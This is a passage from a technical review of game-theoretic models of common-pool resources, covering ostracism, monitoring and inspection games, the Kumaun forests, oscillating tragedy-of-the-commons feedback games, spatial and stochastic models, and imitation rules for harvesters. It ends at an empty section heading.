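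These results depend on the assumption that ostracism hurts a defector no more in a wet year than in a dry one. This is plausible for a loss of standing in the village, but less so for transport to market, since a farmer with a large crop loses more when refused a cart. If the harm from ostracism grew with the harvest, abundant water would weaken restraint less.

Ostracism also does not reduce cooperators' earnings, so nobody gains by leaving it to others, and the erosion that threatens enforcers cannot occur. Sethi and Somanathan object that shunning someone usually means giving up dealings that benefited both sides. Even if ostracism takes nothing from cooperators, the norm can still collapse. In *Regime shifts in a social-ecological system*, Lade, Tavoni and colleagues (2013) found that several kinds of change, alone or in combination, can make it break down suddenly and lead to overuse.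 The sudden shift does not occur in their model if harvesters' behaviour is held fixed, so an ecologist who studied only the water would not expect it.

### Who pays for monitoring?

The models so far assume that users can see who is overusing the resource. If a defector escapes detection some of the time, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. With T for the payoff from overusing while others hold back and R for the payoff when all hold back, as in the previous section, overuse does not pay if

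probability of detection × penalty > T − R.

In the two-user example with T = 5.6 and R = 5, the penalty must exceed 1.2 if the others catch half of all breaches, and 6 if they catch a tenth. Li and colleagues connect this inequality with Ostrom's finding that lasting communities use graduated sanctions, which start mild and increase with repeated offences. Mild penalties are enough when monitoring is frequent, and a mild first penalty does little harm if the accusation is mistaken.

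The inequality takes the probability of detection as given, but detection depends on someone monitoring. Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom modeled this problem as a game about an irrigation canal, which Li and colleagues summarize. One farmer is taking a turn at the water and can steal extra. The next farmer in line can monitor, at a cost C, and detects a theft with probability μ. The first farmer gains B from stealing but pays a fine P if detected. The second farmer who detects a theft receives a reward V, which may be a bounty or the recovered water.

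If the first farmer never steals, the second has no reason to monitor. If the second never monitors, the first steals. And if the second always monitors and the fine is large enough, the first stops stealing, which makes monitoring pointless again. In equilibrium, each therefore acts unpredictably, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. Monitoring pays for itself when the probability of theft times μV equals C, and theft breaks even when the probability of monitoring times μP equals B. This gives

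probability of theft = C/(μV), probability of monitoring = B/(μP).

If B = 2, P = 10, C = 1, V = 4 and μ = 0.5, the first farmer steals half the time and the second monitors 40% of the time. Doubling the fine P to 20 cuts monitoring to 20% but leaves theft at 50%. Halving the monitoring cost C or doubling the reward V would halve the rate of theft.

This objection concerns the monitor's incentives rather than the size of the penalty, so it leaves the deterrence inequality intact. A farmer waiting for water has a personal reason to watch. In a large group sharing a forest, each user gets only a small part of the benefit of catching an offender, and Li and colleagues conclude that the incentive to monitor collapses unless something else supports it, such as social esteem or a common fund for enforcement. In laboratory experiments, people sometimes pay to punish others even when they gain nothing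 materially. Villagers in Kumaun, in the Indian Himalaya, contributed to a fund that paid forest watchmen. Sethi and Somanathan argue that their model extends to this arrangement, with enforcers who punish villagers for not contributing. The arrangement works if that punishment is severe enough and everyone can easily see who has paid.

### Inspectors and regulators

An outside authority can take over the monitoring. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models an inspectorate that allows each user a quota proportional to the current stock. Violators take more than their quota, and the inspectorate catches and fines them with a fixed probability. The stock grows logistically and is again measured as a percentage of the carrying capacity. In the examples below, the quotas add up to 50% of the stock per period, and violators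 take one and a half times their quota.

| Regeneration rate | Probability of detection × fine | Users who obey | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 84% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0% | 25% |

In the first row, everyone obeys the rules and the resource still collapses, because the quotas let users take 50% of a stock that can regrow by at most 30%. Enforcement can only make users follow the quotas, so better inspection can't prevent collapse if the quotas themselves allow it. At a regeneration rate of 0.6, users who obey perfectly still overuse the resource, keeping the stock at 17% and harvesting little more than half of the maximum sustainable yield. When regrowth is fast, the resource survives without effective inspection, and stronger inspection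 only raises the stock.

The starting state does not affect the outcome here, provided that some stock and some users of each type exist at the outset. The inspectors catch the same proportion of violators whether 5% or 95% of users obey, so even the first few cooperators are fully protected. When the users themselves punish violators, as in the two earlier models, restraint needs a critical mass of cooperators, which makes those models bistable. An outside inspectorate can therefore establish restraint in a community with too few cooperators to do so themselves. But Chen and Szolnoki leave out the cost of inspection. If the inspectorate relied on voluntary contributions from users, its strength would again depend on how many of them cooperated.

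Weak inspection can also produce cycles. Sarkar (2023), in *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, added predators to a similar model of a fishery. With moderate regrowth and weak enforcement, users obey when fish are scarce because they would gain little from cheating. The fish recover, cheating becomes worthwhile, and the stock falls again. Raising the fine fivefold ended the cycles and left a steady mixture of obedient users and violators.

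Real regulators adjust their efforts as conditions change. Liu, Li and Hua (2026), in *Tripartite System Dynamics of Cooperation Ecological Resources and Adaptive Regulation*, model a regulator that intervenes more when the resource or the share of cooperators falls below a target and cuts back when both recover. Cooperators also pressure defectors, and this peer pressure grows with the number of cooperators. A state in which everyone cooperates, the resource is abundant and there is no regulation is stable if peer pressure at full cooperation exceeds T − R. This condition is the deterrence inequality with peer pressure in place of the expected fine.

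The regulator can also stay at full strength indefinitely, with an abundant resource and no cooperators. This happens if it directly restores the resource faster than defectors degrade it, but its penalties are too small to make restraint worthwhile. The conditions for the two outcomes can hold at the same time, so the same community may end up in either one, depending on where it starts. For other parameter values, Liu and colleagues find a recurring cycle in which each crackdown temporarily restores cooperation and the resource.

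In this model, if peer pressure alone outweighs the gain from overuse, a temporary crackdown by an outside regulator can bring a community to full restraint, which then lasts after the regulator withdraws. If peer pressure is weaker, full restraint cannot last without the regulator. The model treats the strength of peer pressure as constant, so it leaves out the possibility that regulation itself destroys a community's ability to punish.

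The history of Kumaun's forests suggests that this danger is real. Before the British conquest in 1815, nearly every forest belonged by custom to a particular village, which regulated its use through norms and sometimes through strict rules. Between 1911 and 1917, the colonial government took over vast areas to supply timber for railways, and its restrictions provoked mass protests and huge fires. In 1925 it gave way and opened the less valuable oak forests to all residents of Kumaun. The villages did not regain control of these forests, because the law now allowed residents to ignore village boundaries. In terms of Sethi and Somanathan's model, the government had sharply reduced the damage that enforcers could do to defectors. Villagers began cutting in one another's forests, and in 1931 the conservator of forests reported that the oak was melting away "like an iceberg on the equator".

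## Payoffs that change as the resource runs down

Scarcity can change which behaviour is more profitable, even without the punishment described in the previous section. A crew that fishes hard in a full bay makes money, but in a nearly empty bay the same effort may not cover the fuel. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a simple feedback game that many later models extend. The resource can survive in this game even though its users only imitate success and never plan ahead. It can also collapse, or swing between abundance and depletion indefinitely.

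### One game for plenty and one for scarcity

The model tracks the share x of users who cooperate and the state n of the resource, which runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Users meet in pairs, and their payoffs depend on what both do and on the state of the resource. The standard example uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Full resource, other cooperates | Full resource, other defects | Empty resource, other cooperates | Empty resource, other defects |
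|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator gets | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Defector gets | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

When the resource is full, users face a prisoner's dilemma. When it is empty, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting are swapped, so cooperating gives a user a higher payoff whatever the other does. In between, each payoff is an average of its full and empty values, weighted by how full the resource is. For example, two cooperators each get 3 when the resource is full and 5 when it is empty, so when it is a quarter full they each get 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5.

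Two cooperators earn more from an empty resource than from a full one, which is odd but does not affect behaviour. Replicator dynamics depend only on the difference between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs, so subtracting 3 from every payoff for the empty resource would give the same dynamics. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, reduce the eight payoffs to four such differences and interpret these as incentives to lead or follow a "gold rush" (a switch to overuse when the resource is rich) or a conservation movement (a switch to restraint when it is poor).

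| Incentive | Resource | What all others do | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁, to lead a gold rush | rich | cooperate | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| G₂, to follow a gold rush | rich | defect | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| M₁, to lead a conservation movement | poor | defect | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| M₂, to follow a conservation movement | poor | cooperate | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Cooperators' payoff advantage over defectors is then

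(1 − n)[M₁(1 − x) + M₂x] − n[G₂(1 − x) + G₁x],

and x rises or falls with this advantage, as in the replicator equation of the first section. The resource changes according to

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)],

where θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource, relative to the rate at which defectors degrade it. The resource improves whenever more than 1/(1 + θ) of the users cooperate. *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* (2023) contrasts such gradual change with stochastic games, in which the environment jumps between discrete states.

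In the example, the cooperators' advantage simplifies to (1 − 2n)(1 + x), which is positive when the resource is less than half full and negative when it is more than half full. If θ = 1, the resource holds steady when half the users cooperate. The balance point is therefore at half cooperators and a half-full resource. The system stays there if it starts there, but from any other mixed state it circles the balance point and returns to where it began.

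Suppose the resource starts 90% full and half the users cooperate. Overuse gives the higher payoff while the resource is more than half full, so cooperators dwindle to 8% of users by the time it falls to half. Restraint then gives the higher payoff, but defectors are still the majority and the resource keeps falling. It reaches its low of 10% when half the users cooperate again. As the resource recovers past half, cooperators peak at 96%, overuse again gives the higher payoff, and the cycle repeats. Starting at 60% instead gives a smaller cycle, with the resource between 40% and 60% and cooperators between 38% and 63%. Over a full cycle of any size, the resource level and the share of cooperators both average exactly one half.

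### Survival, cycles and collapse

These closed loops depend on an exact balance between the incentives. Weitz and colleagues worked out what happens for any payoffs in the poor state, provided that overuse pays in the rich one (G₁ and G₂ are positive). The resource settles at a steady level above zero if

M₁ > 0 and −θM₁ < M₂ < (G₁/G₂)M₁.

If M₁ is positive and M₂ exceeds the upper limit, the cycles grow. If M₁ is zero or negative, or M₂ is below the lower limit, the resource collapses. The table uses the example's payoffs for the full resource (G₁ = 2, G₂ = 1) with θ = 1, and varies only the incentives in the poor state.

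| M₁ (to lead a movement) | M₂ (to follow a movement) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Closed loops around a half-full resource |
| 2 | 2 | Resource steady at 57% |
| 1 | 3 | Growing cycles |
| 1 | −0.5 | Resource steady at 14% |
| 1 | −2 | Collapse, with a third of users still cooperating |
| −1 | 5 | Collapse, with everyone defecting |

The upper limit on M₂ is equivalent to G₁M₁ > G₂M₂, which means the incentives to lead must be stronger than the incentives to follow. If the incentives to follow are stronger, each switch of behaviour speeds up as more users join, and it overshoots. Stronger incentives to lead leave latecomers with less to gain, and the swings die down.

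In the growing cycles, the resource gets closer to empty and to full each time and stays longer near each extreme. Weitz and colleagues call this an "oscillating tragedy of the commons". In the equations, a few cooperators can restore the resource from any level above zero. But a fish stock that had shrunk to a millionth of its former size would be gone, so for many real resources the growing cycles would end in collapse. The cycles also cannot last in a finite population, because chance eventually eliminates one type of user.

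The last row of the table shows why the incentive to lead matters so much. When the resource is nearly empty and everyone else defects, a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors, so cooperation never starts to spread. A community of cooperators eventually ends up in the same state. It restores the resource, which makes overuse profitable, and defectors then take over and deplete the resource permanently.

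At a steady positive resource level, the share of cooperators is 1/(1 + θ) regardless of payoffs, because restoration and degradation balance only at that share. A stronger incentive for restraint in the poor state raises the level at which the resource settles but doesn't change the long-run share of cooperators.

The payoffs and θ determine the outcome from any mixed starting state, except that the starting state sets the size of the closed loops. How fast the resource changes relative to imitation affects how the cycles look, but not whether they grow or die out.

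### Resources that regrow by themselves

The resource in this model doesn't change when left alone, because only cooperators restore it, whereas fish and grass regrow without help. To model resources that regrow, Tilman and colleagues replaced the resource equation with logistic growth minus harvesting, in which cooperators fish with low effort and defectors with high effort. They assumed that some stock remains even when everyone fishes with high effort, so collapse is impossible in this version. They measured n between the stock levels that result when everyone uses high effort and when everyone uses low effort. For example, if a bay holds 20 tonnes when everyone fishes hard and 50 when everyone fishes lightly, n is 0 at 20 tonnes and 1 at 50. The stock always moves toward the level that current behaviour can support, so n moves toward x.

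The two incentives to lead decide which outcomes are possible:

| | Leading a conservation movement does not pay (M₁ < 0) | Leading a conservation movement pays (M₁ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading a gold rush does not pay (G₁ < 0) | Bistability between universal restraint and universal overuse | Universal restraint is stable; a mix of both types or a cycle can also exist |
| Leading a gold rush pays (G₁ > 0) | Universal overuse is stable; a mix or a cycle can also exist | A single outcome, either a steady mix or a cycle |

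The upper left cell resembles the communities in the previous section that punish or shun defectors.

If both kinds of leading pay, a cycle requires that G₂ and M₂ are also positive and that G₂M₂ is greater than G₁M₁. This is the condition for growing cycles in the original model, but here the resource must also respond slowly enough compared with the users. The swapped payoffs of the standard example give G₁M₁ = G₂M₂, so they cannot produce a cycle however slowly the resource responds. Tilman and colleagues' formulas still put the balance point at half cooperators and n = ½, but the system now settles there.

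With M₁ = 1 and M₂ = 3, which led to growing cycles in the table above, the self-renewing resource settles at n = 0.58. It cycles only if n closes less than about 6.5% of its distance from x per unit of time. One unit is the time in which a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of users of the better strategy to users of the worse one by 2.7. In the bay described above, with a regeneration rate of 0.4, the stock closes about 15% of the distance per period, so it would cycle only if users imitated one another fast enough to fit more than two such units into one period. A higher regeneration rate makes a steady outcome more likely because scarcity becomes apparent before too many users have switched to overuse.

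Regrowth can also make the outcome depend on the starting state. With M₁ = −1 and M₂ = 5, the original model always ends in collapse. If the resource renews itself and responds fast enough, either everyone overuses it or it settles at n = 0.63 with 63% cooperators. The community needs enough cooperators and enough stock at the start to reach the better outcome, since nobody gains by being the first to hold back.

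Tilman and colleagues traced the disagreement about speed to the way Weitz and colleagues model the resource. In the Weitz model, the resource has a single tipping point. It grows toward full whenever the share of cooperators is above 1/(1 + θ) and shrinks toward empty whenever the share is below. Tilman and colleagues imagined a resource made of many parts, each with its own tipping point, and found that speed matters unless all the tipping points coincide. Cycles that persist at every speed therefore seem to be a special case that few real resources are likely to match exactly.

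### Neighbours and local depletion

In the models so far, any user can meet any other, and everyone draws on the same stock. On a pasture, users mostly deal with their neighbours and graze nearby land. Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, placed 10,000 users on a square grid, each playing against adjacent users. Every site had its own resource, which could stay put, spread gradually or equalise across the grid instantly. Lin and Weitz kept the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for a full resource and ran 20 simulations for each combination of M₁ and M₂.

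When M₂ was positive and M₁ negative, local interaction on the grid let the resource survive for some payoffs, whereas in the original model it always collapses. When M₁ was positive and M₂ negative, the resource survived for a narrower range of payoffs on the grid than in the original model. The likely reason is that cooperators form clusters. A cooperator inside a cluster mostly meets other cooperators, so its success depends more on M₂ and less on M₁.

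The patterns depended on how the resource spread. When it stayed in place, cooperators advanced in circular waves, leaving restored patches that defectors then invaded. When it spread gradually, small groups of cooperators moved around, followed by defectors. When it evened out instantly, one large cluster expanded and shrank by increasing amounts until the cooperators died out. In the grid simulations, Lin and Weitz saw persistent cycles only with instant spreading, where every user faced the same scarcity at the same time.

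*Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2024) models a larger grid of 160,000 users and a resource that cannot spread. Each user gets half of its supply from its own plot and an eighth from each of the four plots next to it. Instead of imitating others, users compare their payoff with what the opposite choice would have earned them against the same neighbours. When a neighbourhood of defectors used up 0.5% of a plot's capacity per round, the whole grid swung between plenty and scarcity. At 1.6%, the swings faded into a patchwork of cooperators and defectors, and the totals changed only slightly. A fast-responding resource again brought stability, even though this one does not regrow by itself.

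### Fluctuating access

Weather can change how much of a resource users can reach without changing how much exists. In Chen, Guan and Wu (2026), in *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, random fluctuations with an average of zero affect the availability that determines payoffs. One might expect them to cancel out over time. But in the model a strategy's chance of spreading is a curved function of its payoff advantage, so a good surprise and an equally large bad one do not quite offset each other. On average, the fluctuations add

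(½ − x)sk²D²

to cooperators' advantage. Here k is the standard deviation of the fluctuations, s measures how strongly payoffs affect reproduction, and D is the change in cooperators' advantage between an empty and a full resource. The term favours whichever type is in the minority, so it pushes the population back toward an even split.

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 with θ = 1, this push turns the endless loops into a spiral toward the balance point. If a full resource is 1, fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.2 are enough to do this in the equations. In simulations with 40,000 individuals, the swings got smaller as the fluctuations grew. With other payoffs and a θ below 1/3 or above 3, fluctuations can have the opposite effect.

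Chen and colleagues also raised the payoff for mutual defection in a full resource from 1 to 2, which makes the cycles grow. Fluctuations can still stabilise the system, but with s = 0.1 and θ = 1, their formula gives a required standard deviation of about 0.68. Availability would then often be negative or far above the resource's full capacity, which the model permits but is impossible for a real resource. Stronger selection would lower the required standard deviation, but the formula relies on an approximation for weak selection. It is therefore plausible that fluctuations could stabilise cycles that neither grow nor shrink, but less plausible that they could stabilise growing ones.

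Randomness had the opposite effect in the fish war, where users abandoned restraint because they could not tell a bad year from cheating. The imitators in this model draw no conclusions about one another, so a bad year cannot make them suspect cheating.

### Sharing the resource with a greedy population

Neighbouring countries may fish the same sea under different rules. Paarporn and Nelson (2024), in *Two competing populations with a common environmental resource*, combined a responsible population, whose incentives would sustain the resource if it were alone, with a greedy one whose members always defect. The resource collapses if the greedy population extracts faster than the responsible one could restore it with all its members cooperating. Take the responsible incentives M₁ = M₂ = 2 from the earlier table, with θ = 1 and the same payoffs for a full resource. Their formulas give:

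| Greedy extraction rate | Responsible users who cooperate | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 51% |
| Above 1 | 100% | 0% |

The resource barely declines before it collapses, because more and more responsible users hold back to make up for the greedy population. An observer would therefore get much earlier warning from the rising share of cooperators than from the stock.

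Paarporn and Nelson then let a leader choose the greedy population's extraction rate to maximize its harvest. With these incentives, the best choice is a rate of 1, the most the resource can bear. When there are several greedy populations, they still extract this maximum in total in the symmetric equilibrium that Vahmian and Paarporn found, and each gets a smaller share as their number grows.

As greedy populations are added, the resource level depends on M₂. If M₂ is positive, the level approaches M₂/(M₂ + G₁) at best, which is 50% in the example. If M₂ is zero or negative, the level falls to zero. The positive limit is a best case because, when greedy extraction exactly matches the maximum restoration rate, the resource can settle anywhere between zero and that level, depending on where it starts. Vahmian and Paarporn assume that the leaders count on the highest level.

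A government that wants to strengthen the responsible population can reward restraint when few others hold back, which raises M₁, or when many others do, which raises M₂. Paarporn and Nelson found that raising M₂ helps the resource far more, because nearly all responsible users already cooperate at the greedy population's preferred rate, so M₁ hardly applies to anyone. In the example, increasing M₂ from 2 to 3 raises the resource from 50% to 60%, but the same increase in M₁ leaves it at 50%. M₁ still has to be positive for the responsible population to sustain the resource by itself. If M₂ rose above 4 in this example, that population alone would go through growing cycles.

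### When does restraint pay in a poor environment?

All these models assume that in a poor environment, a user at least sometimes does better by showing restraint. In the original game, this must be true even for a lone cooperator among defectors. The models' results depend mostly on this assumption, which is false for many resources. Where harvesting is free, as in several examples in the first section, a user who takes a larger share always gets more, however little is left.

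Chen and colleagues justify the assumption in their 2024 grid model by noting that cooperators can regenerate resources in a hostile environment. That is not enough if everyone benefits equally, because defectors get the same improvement without the effort. Restoration gives cooperators an advantage only if much of the benefit comes back to them. For example, bacteria living with legumes fix nitrogen that feeds the legumes first and leaks into the soil later. Legumes therefore spread in poor soil, even among grasses. Once the soil is rich, grasses can invade because they use the nitrogen without helping to produce it. Tilman and colleagues expect such systems to tend to cycle, since established species usually spread more easily than newcomers establish themselves. Weitz and colleagues suggest that bacteria producing a useful enzyme have a similar advantage when the enzyme is scarce.

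In a fishery, the cost of harvesting can make restraint pay. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, in the *Supplementary Information for “Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks”*, show that M₁ is positive only if fishing runs at a loss when everyone fishes hard. Light fishing then pays only in that it loses less money. The example resource from the first section has a carrying capacity of 100, a regeneration rate of 0.4 and costs that make fishing break even at a stock of 20. Suppose users would take 20% of the stock per period if all cooperated and 36% if all defected. With everyone defecting, the stock would fall to 10 and all would lose money. Instead, the stock settles at 20, with a quarter of the users cooperating.

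This is the open-access outcome of the Gordon-Schaefer model. The feedback between stock and payoffs prevents collapse but does not stop the overuse. If defectors' boats could take only 28%, universal defection would leave a stock of 30. Fishing is still profitable at that level, so everyone would defect. More stock would survive than in the mixed population, because the boats' limited capacity would protect it better than the users' incentives do.

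In such a fishery, leading and following pay equally well, so the fishery settles down without cycles. Tilman and colleagues found cycles when users became more skilled at whichever method was common, which makes following more attractive. A market price that falls as the total catch rises produced no cycles, since it affects everyone alike. But when the maximum price is high, it can produce two stable outcomes, and the starting state again affects which one the fishery reaches.

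A government can also create the incentive. Vahmian and Paarporn interpret the payoffs in the poor state as a policy, such as subsidies for restraint. This is plausible if an authority can measure the stock, tell who is holding back, and has money to spend when the resource yields least. For M₁ to be positive, the policy must also reward the first cooperator. The inspectors in the previous section can achieve this, but ostracism cannot, because it needs a critical mass of cooperators.

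## How many users a resource can carry: populations that imitate and grow

The feedback games in the previous section track only the share of users who cooperate, so they give the same results for ten users as for ten thousand. The number of users does matter in *Coevolution of Resource and Strategies in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas*, whose logistic stock the first section introduced. Each cooperator removes a fraction e_C of the stock per period, and each defector removes a larger fraction e_D. If B is the stock as a share of the carrying capacity and x is the share of cooperators among N users, then

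dB/dt = rB(1 − B) − N[xe_C + (1 − x)e_D]B.

The model assumes that Ne_C < r < Ne_D, so the stock survives universal restraint but not universal overuse.

### The limit on the number of cooperators

If everyone cooperates, the stock settles at 1 − Ne_C/r, which is above zero only if there are fewer than r/e_C users. In the table, the regeneration rate is 1, each cooperator takes 5% of the stock per period, and each defector takes 15%. Stocks and harvests are percentages of the carrying capacity.

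| Users | Stock if all cooperate | Joint harvest | Harvest per user | Cooperators needed for the stock to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 18.8 | 3.75 | 0% |
| 7 | 65 | 22.8 | 3.25 | 7% |
| 10 | 50 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 15 | 25 | 18.8 | 1.25 | 83% |
| 19 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.25 | 97% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Survival impossible |

Ten cooperators harvest the maximum sustainable yield. Fifteen harvest a quarter less in total, and twenty exhaust the stock even though none of them takes more than 5% of it.

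The last column gives the share of cooperators at which total harvesting equals r, which is (Ne_D − r)/(N(e_D − e_C)). The model's assumption holds for 7 to 19 users. With six or fewer, some stock remains even if everyone defects. As the group approaches twenty, a single defector is enough to destroy the resource.

A logistic stock shrinks gradually as users join, which gives some warning. But many animal populations die out once they fall below a minimum size, because the survivors cannot find mates or defend themselves. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. *The role of the Allee effect in common-pool resource and its sustainability* (Tu, Menegazzo and colleagues, 2024) replaces logistic growth with rB(B/A − 1)(1 − B), which is negative when the stock is below the minimum, A. The resource can then support at most r(1 − A)²/(4Ae_C) cooperators. If A is 30% of capacity, eight cooperators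 from the example keep the stock at 70%, and adding a ninth destroys it.

The same formula gives a limit of 40 cooperators if A is 10%, twice as many as without a minimum viable stock. The limit is higher because dividing by a small A also speeds up growth at high stock levels, raising the maximum yield about fivefold. Comparing this formula with the logistic model therefore does not separate the danger of a minimum viable stock from the effect of a change in productivity.

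### Copying other users

So far the share of cooperators has been fixed. In the simplest update rule in *Coevolution of Resource and Strategies*, a randomly chosen user i looks at another user j and adopts j's strategy with probability

½ + (w/2)(U_j − U_i)/ΔU,

where U is a user's harvest, ΔU is the largest possible difference between two harvests, and w is a "greed parameter" between −1 and 1. In a large population, this gives

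dx/dt = −wBx(1 − x).

A defector always harvests more than a cooperator from the same stock. If w is positive, users tend to copy those who earn more, so cooperators decline, as in ordinary replicator dynamics. But the paper assumes that w is negative, giving its focus on sustaining the resource as the reason. Users in its model therefore tend to copy those who earn less.

The paper tests two other imitation rules, also with a negative w. In the Moran process, the chance of copying a user depends on how that user's harvest compares with the population average. The Fermi process allows for random influences on the comparison. All three rules lead to the same two stable outcomes: either everyone cooperates or the stock is gone.

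Which of them occurs depends on the starting state, because imitation slows down as the stock shrinks. When little is left to harvest, cooperators and defectors earn almost the same, so users have little reason to switch. Cooperators must therefore become numerous enough before the stock runs out. In the equations, with ten users and w = −1, the starting share of cooperators must be at least 12% if the resource is full, 18% if it is half full and 31% if it is a tenth full. The required share approaches 50% when the resource is nearly empty.

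When w has its usual positive sign, the good outcome disappears. Suppose w = 1, the resource starts half full, and 99% of a large population with the same total harvest rates cooperate. By the time half have switched to defection, the stock is down to 19%. It then dies out while about 28% are still cooperating. *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* reports that a positive w always depletes the stock. The agreement among the three imitation rules is therefore only weak evidence that the result is robust, because all three share the assumption it depends on. The limit on the number of users doesn't depend on the sign of w.

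People sometimes behave as a negative w would predict. In *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game*, Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues (2021) used the same equations to describe an online game played at universities in China and the United States. Half the players cooperated at the start. When the organisers paid players for their own harvests, about 20% of the Chinese players and 40% of the American players ended up cooperating. When they paid only the group with the larger total harvest, about 80% and 60% did. Cooperation therefore spread in the second version, which corresponds to a negative w. But w only describes this change, because the group reward caused it and the payoffs in the imitation rule leave that reward out.

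In simulations by Tu and colleagues, imitation networks with few connections helped cooperators when w was positive and harmed them when w was negative.

### Responding to the stock itself

In the other three rules in *Coevolution of Resource and Strategies*, users look at the stock and ignore one another's harvests. Under the linear rule, a cooperator who reconsiders becomes a defector with probability B, and a defector becomes a cooperator with probability 1 − B. The share of cooperators then follows

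dx/dt = 1 − x − B,

and the stock settles at (r − Ne_C)/(r − Ne_C + Ne_D) from any starting level above zero. Ten users keep it at 25% with three quarters of them cooperating, and obtain 75% of the maximum yield. Fifteen users keep it at 10%, and nineteen at under 2%. At twenty, the stock dies out, because even users who respond perfectly to scarcity can do no more than all cooperate.

Under the step rule, users defect when the resource is more than half full and cooperate when it is less than half full. With 11 to 19 users, everyone ends up cooperating, and the stock reaches the level shown in the table above. With seven to nine users, universal cooperation would raise the stock above half and users would defect again, so the stock hovers around half full.

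The logistic rule replaces the sudden step with an S-shaped curve of steepness k. If the curve is too flat, users barely respond to scarcity. At k = 0.1, a low value that the paper tests, only 51% of users cooperate even when the resource is empty. Larger groups have to respond more sharply to scarcity. With fifteen users, the stock can recover only if more than 83% of them cooperate, which requires a k above 3.2. With nineteen users, k must be above 7.2.

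*Impact of resource availability and conformity effect* combines imitation with these responses by letting w change sign. In one version, users copy lower earners when the resource is less than half full and higher earners when it is fuller. In another, they copy lower earners when cooperators are in the majority and higher earners when defectors are. The results for all the rules are:

| What users do | Fate of the stock | Does the starting state matter? |
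|---|---|---|
| Copy those who earn more | Collapse | No |
| Copy those who earn less | Survival or collapse | Yes |
| Copy lower earners only when the stock is low | Survival or collapse | Yes |
| Copy lower earners only when most users cooperate | Survival or collapse | Yes |
| Respond directly and strongly to scarcity | Survival | No |
| Respond directly but too weakly | Collapse | No |

The stock can be harder to sustain when users follow the majority. Seven users need only 7% cooperators to sustain it, but if they follow the majority, most of them must cooperate at the start to ensure that the stock survives.

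Two rules in the table make users more restrained when the stock is low, but only the direct response works from every starting state. Imitation stops when the stock is nearly gone and cannot start without cooperators to copy. Users who respond directly keep switching to cooperation even when nobody else cooperates and little is left to harvest.

The payoffs do not explain why users would hold back when the stock is low. In the feedback games, scarcity could make restraint more profitable, but here a defector harvests three times as much as a cooperator at every stock level. The direct rules assume this restraint, and they fit users who follow an agreed rule or care about the future better than users who seek the largest immediate harvest.

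### Chance in finite populations

All these equations describe populations so large that chance averages out. *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates each change of strategy, each unit harvested and each unit regrown as a separate random event. The simulated users both imitate one another and respond to scarcity. Cooperators are more likely to defect when the stock is high and many others defect, and defectors are more likely to cooperate when the stock is low and many others cooperate.

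The main simulation has 200 users and a resource of up to 1,000 units. The regeneration rate is 1, and the total harvest rate would be 0.5 if all cooperated and 1.5 if all defected, as for the ten users above. In an infinite population, the stock settles at 25% of capacity, with 75% of users cooperating. The stock overshoots first because users respond to its level while their earlier choices are still changing it, but each swing is about 15% as large as the one before. Caruso and colleagues prove that the infinite population cannot cycle forever.

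With 200 users, the swings never die out because chance events keep disturbing the system before it can settle. If a few more users than expected defect, the stock falls. The lower stock then leads users to cooperate again, and the system overshoots. The disturbances have no regular rhythm, but the system amplifies those close to its natural cycle of about 15 time units. If users change strategy very slowly compared with regrowth, the stock returns to balance with little or no overshooting, and this cycle largely disappears.

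The number of users affects only the strength of the noise, because the model divides the same total harvest rate among however many users there are. Chance fluctuations in the share of cooperators are proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of users, and those in regrowth and harvesting are inversely proportional to the square root of the resource's capacity. For the main simulation, the paper's linear approximation implies typical deviations of about 4 percentage points in the stock and 7 in the share of cooperators, so the cycles are fairly mild. With a hundred times as many users and resource units, both deviations would be a tenth as large. Much smaller groups would be at greater risk of losing their last cooperator by chance. The remaining defectors would then have no cooperator to copy and would destroy the stock.

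Caruso and colleagues compared the model with 63 years of fish landings. They kept 188 data series, covering countries, regions and income groups. In 162 of them, the strongest fluctuation was a single cycle over the 63 years, the slowest the record could show. In 11 others, including the total for low-income countries, it was a cycle of about 31 years. The model reproduced the difference between high- and low-income countries when the researchers assumed heavier fishing and slower behaviour change in rich countries.

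This is weak support for the model. The researchers chose the harvest and adjustment rates to suit each group, and a 63-year record contains only two 31-year cycles. With the settings for rich countries, the model's formula gives a cycle of about 62 years, which is too long to tell apart from a slow trend in such a record. In a statistical test, 186 of the series looked like filtered random noise. That counts against a purely deterministic explanation, but the noise could come from weather or markets as easily as from the finite number of boats.

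### When the number of users grows

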